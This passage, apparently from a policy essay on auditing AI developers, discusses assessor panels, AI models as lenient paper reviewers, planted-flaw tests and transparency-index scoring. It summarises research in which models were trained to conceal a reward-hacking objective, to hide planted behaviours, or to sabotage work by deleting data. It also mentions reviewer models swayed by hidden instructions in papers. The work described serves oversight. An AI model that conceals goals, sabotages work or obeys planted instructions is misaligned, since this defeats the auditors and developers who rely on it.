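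The members would therefore need different evidence. One could test the model, another interview staff, and a third examine the company's records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors, mainly because one organization may not have all the necessary expertise. To protect secrets, they also suggest measures such as letting only some of the team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Such measures would let a panel form, but most members would then depend on a colleague's account of the material, as company panels often do.

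Finding panel members would also be hard. Other audit firms understand the work but may want the same client next year. Rival labs have the expertise but also a commercial interest in the result, and government testers answer to politicians. Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditors. That would make panels more independent but would shrink an already small pool of candidates for some years. The shortage would also weaken random assignment of auditors, because a developer that knows only two firms are eligible can try to please both.

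A panel would multiply the fees, might delay a launch, and would give more people a chance to leak secrets. Members who expected to judge each other's clients could exchange lenient votes. A developer could also use confidentiality as an excuse to keep out a strict member. If members recorded their verdicts before the discussion and the panel published them with its final verdict, readers could at least see when the final verdict was more favourable than the individual ones.

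### AI models as extra raters

An AI model could be added to an assessment panel cheaply and run inside the developer's own secure systems. It has no future contract to lose by being strict, but it may be lenient for other reasons. Fichtl and colleagues show how much this leniency can vary between models.

| Reviewer | Average score | Papers the conference accepted | Papers it rejected | Difference |
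|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Llama 4 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

The comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted. Even so, Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave accepted and rejected papers almost the same score.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found similar compression with two older open models and 165 papers from the same conference. People gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while the models' averages for every group fell between 7.0 and 8.1. When the models could not see a paper's figures, half of their reviews described them anyway. Alharbi also had one of the models act as an editor, who read the paper and both reviews and then accepted or rejected it. Its decisions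 matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. A rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6 matched them equally often, so the second layer of AI judgement added nothing measurable.

*Comparison of DeepSeek AI and Human Reviewers in Structured Evaluation* (Balasubramanian, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) tested the model DeepSeek R1 against a journal's chief editor on 11 neurosurgery manuscripts. DeepSeek gave every manuscript the top mark for its study objective, so those ratings could not distinguish between manuscripts. According to the published table of scores, DeepSeek gave six manuscripts full marks on all five questions, and the editor gave full marks to two. The gap was widest for novelty, which requires more judgement than checking whether an article states its aim. A comparison with one editor on 11 manuscripts is weak evidence alone, but the results agree with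 those of the larger studies.

The effect is smaller when people write reviews with AI help. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of real ICLR reviews, at least 15.8% of which were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted reviews scored papers only about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, though this raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

AI raters may also prefer AI-written text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by AI than to matched papers written by people. Human judges who did not know who wrote each paper preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the AI paper in 33.3%. An AI rater might therefore score a safety report higher than its evidence justifies if the developer drafted it with an AI model.

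All these studies concern scientific papers, and developers have since released stronger models, so the exact figures may not apply to current AI assessments. Replacing an AI rater can also raise scores. If a panel had switched from GPT-5 to Qwen3, its AI member's average score would have risen by 1.1 points with no change in the papers. Someone would have to measure each new AI rater's leniency on old cases before using it.

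AI models look more useful for finding faults than for giving scores. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, a single GPT-5 review of a conference paper mentioned 52% of the weaknesses the human reviewers raised collectively. A single human review covered 27% of those the other human reviewers raised. Much of GPT-5's advantage came from length, since it typically listed 36 points and a person 11. A panel could have an AI model list faults and require the human members to answer each serious one, without giving the model a vote. This would mostly take up the members' reading time.

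Developers could game an AI rater more easily than a person. If they had access to the same model, they could revise a report until the model approved it. Keeping the choice of model secret would make this harder. Fichtl and colleagues cite work on AI reviewers that are vulnerable to instructions hidden in a paper. Searching documents for hidden text would help against this.

### Planting flaws to test the assessor

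Back-checks were part of the system that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. For many AI tests, a second team could rerun a random sample. The developer would have to keep a copy of the exact model tested, because updates can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn. But repeating a test does not help if both teams overlook the same flaw. Seeded flaws avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows what the assessor should find.

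In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a flaw planted in a model. They trained the model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (seeking high scores in training without doing what the developer wants), and then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. This shows that auditors can uncover a concealed flaw, but four teams are too few to measure how reliably they do so. If each team had only a 50% chance of success, three or more of the four would still succeed 31% of the time.

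People cannot play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the same model to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours in other models, but a person had to read through the many suspicious conversations it produced. The researchers had developed the first agent partly on the game they used to test it, so its results may overstate its ability.

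Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in four versions of the model, making 56 models in all. The four versions combined two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

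The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool, in which a second AI model wrote many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue. The suspect model's training method mattered at least as much. Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest. An assessor's score therefore means little unless other assessors have faced flaws of similar difficulty. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise accidentally in ordinary training.

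Allowing ten guesses rewards an assessor who suspects everything, so a test should include clean systems and count false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent first tested all five. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and classified every model correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time. This was an easy case because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

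The automated agent's overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when the agent averaged and summarized thousands of these notes. So a summary can be too favourable even when the detailed findings are accurate and nobody wants a lenient verdict. Assessors could guard against this by always reporting their worst findings beside the average.

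Suppose a regulator plants ten flaws and investigates any assessor who misses five or more. A careful assessor who misses a fifth of flaws on average would be investigated about 3% of the time, and a careless one who misses half would be investigated about 62% of the time. Planting more flaws makes the test fairer to careful assessors and better at catching careless ones.

| Flaws planted | Misses that start an investigation | Careful assessor investigated | Careless assessor investigated |
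|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or more | 3% | 62% |
| 20 | 8 or more | 3% | 87% |

The regulator could spread the 20 flaws over several audits. The calculation assumes that missing one flaw does not make missing another more likely. The regulator would learn less from flaws that were all of one kind, because an assessor who lacked the right tool would miss them all.

A test like this measures how well an assessor detects flaws. It also measures candour, meaning willingness to report what one has found, but only if the assessor cannot tell which flaws are planted. Otherwise the assessor can report all the planted flaws it finds and stay silent about the developer's own. An assessor who mistakes a planted flaw for a real one has the usual reason to play it down. If that assessor finds eight of ten planted flaws and reports six, outsiders see four misses and cannot tell which flaws the assessor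 failed to find and which it chose not to report. Outsiders could tell if the assessor had to file working notes with a third party during the audit.

Planting a flaw in a real audit requires the developer's help, and the developer's staff could warn an assessor they liked or choose easy flaws to make a friendly firm look good. A regulator should therefore choose the flaws and tell as few employees as possible. Someone would also have to keep the flawed version from reaching customers. Training flawed models takes time and computing power, and assessors will spend part of each audit on planted defects.

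Planting errors in documents would be cheaper. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 of the papers, for example by changing a figure in the abstract so that it contradicted the results, and checked that each error was detectable. The AI reviewers found only 12.1% of them. A one-sentence instruction to cross-check raised this to 22.2%, so the models had missed some errors only because they hadn't been told to look. A regulator could alter a safety report in the same way before an assessor read it, and tell the assessor afterwards.

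Assessors could also practise on the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues released. This costs developers nothing, but it tests only skill, because everyone knows the flaws are planted. Firms could study the published answers in advance, so a licensing exam would need new models each year.

### Raising the standard without losing the comparison

Unlike a cap, a fixed standard lets every safe system pass, but ratings cluster near the top once most developers can meet it. The assessor can then re-anchor the scale by changing what each score requires. This lets the scale separate the strongest systems again, but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

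The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows both effects. Researchers at American universities score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria about what the companies disclose, such as how they acquired their training data. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company can earn a point by disclosing a bad result. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of the first three editions.

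| Edition | Companies scored | Criteria | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | New 100, of which 9 unchanged | 41 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came partly from new disclosures. The researchers had begun asking companies to submit reports about themselves, and the companies published new information on 16.6 criteria on average. But Wan and colleagues decided that some points had been too easy to earn. A company could get one for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so stating that a language model can generate text might have been enough. The 2025 version requires a list of the abilities that the company specifically trained the model to have. The researchers wrote 55 new criteria for 2025 and adapted another 36 from old ones.

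The average then fell by 17 points. Companies may have become more secretive, but the criteria were also stricter, and both the mix of companies and the way the researchers gathered information had changed. The averages alone don't show how much each of these contributed to the drop.

Wan and colleagues scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, so new entrants do not explain the whole fall. The other two improved despite the harder criteria, with IBM rising from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. OpenAI had named its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, so some of the decline in scores reflected a real drop in disclosure.

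The nine unchanged criteria are the best link between the editions, but on a score based on those nine alone, a single changed answer would move a company by 11 points. A more reliable method is to score the same companies on both sets of criteria in the year of the change. If the old criteria had given the 2025 companies an average of 52, then 6 points of the fall would have come from the companies and 11 from the new criteria. AI assessors could do the same whenever they revised a standard, by judging a few systems under both the old and new rules.

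Scoring everything twice would add to work that is already slow. The 2025 index took a year, with two people independently scoring each company on each criterion. They agreed 89.4% of the time and discussed the rest. A safety standard would take even more work, because assessors would have to test a company's claims, not just look for them.

Companies can influence even a standard they don't write. After the researchers sent out provisional scores in 2025, companies supplied corrections and new information, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. Many of those changes were probably deserved, and some came from new disclosures, which the index is meant to encourage. But companies that ask for missing points have no reason to report undeserved ones, so appeals will tend to raise scores even if each decision is reasonable. An assessor could offset this by rechecking a random sample of the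 points it has awarded.

A company can also decline to take part. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024 and seven did in 2025. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public information, and these scored about half as high on average as the submitted ones, partly because outsiders could not find everything. An AI assessor who needs a developer's permission to see its systems could not work around a refusal this way, and might keep an old standard to avoid losing access.

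Re-anchoring can also hide leniency. An assessor under pressure could replace hard criteria with easier ones and describe the change as modernization. Scoring the same systems under both versions would expose this if the assessor published both sets of scores.
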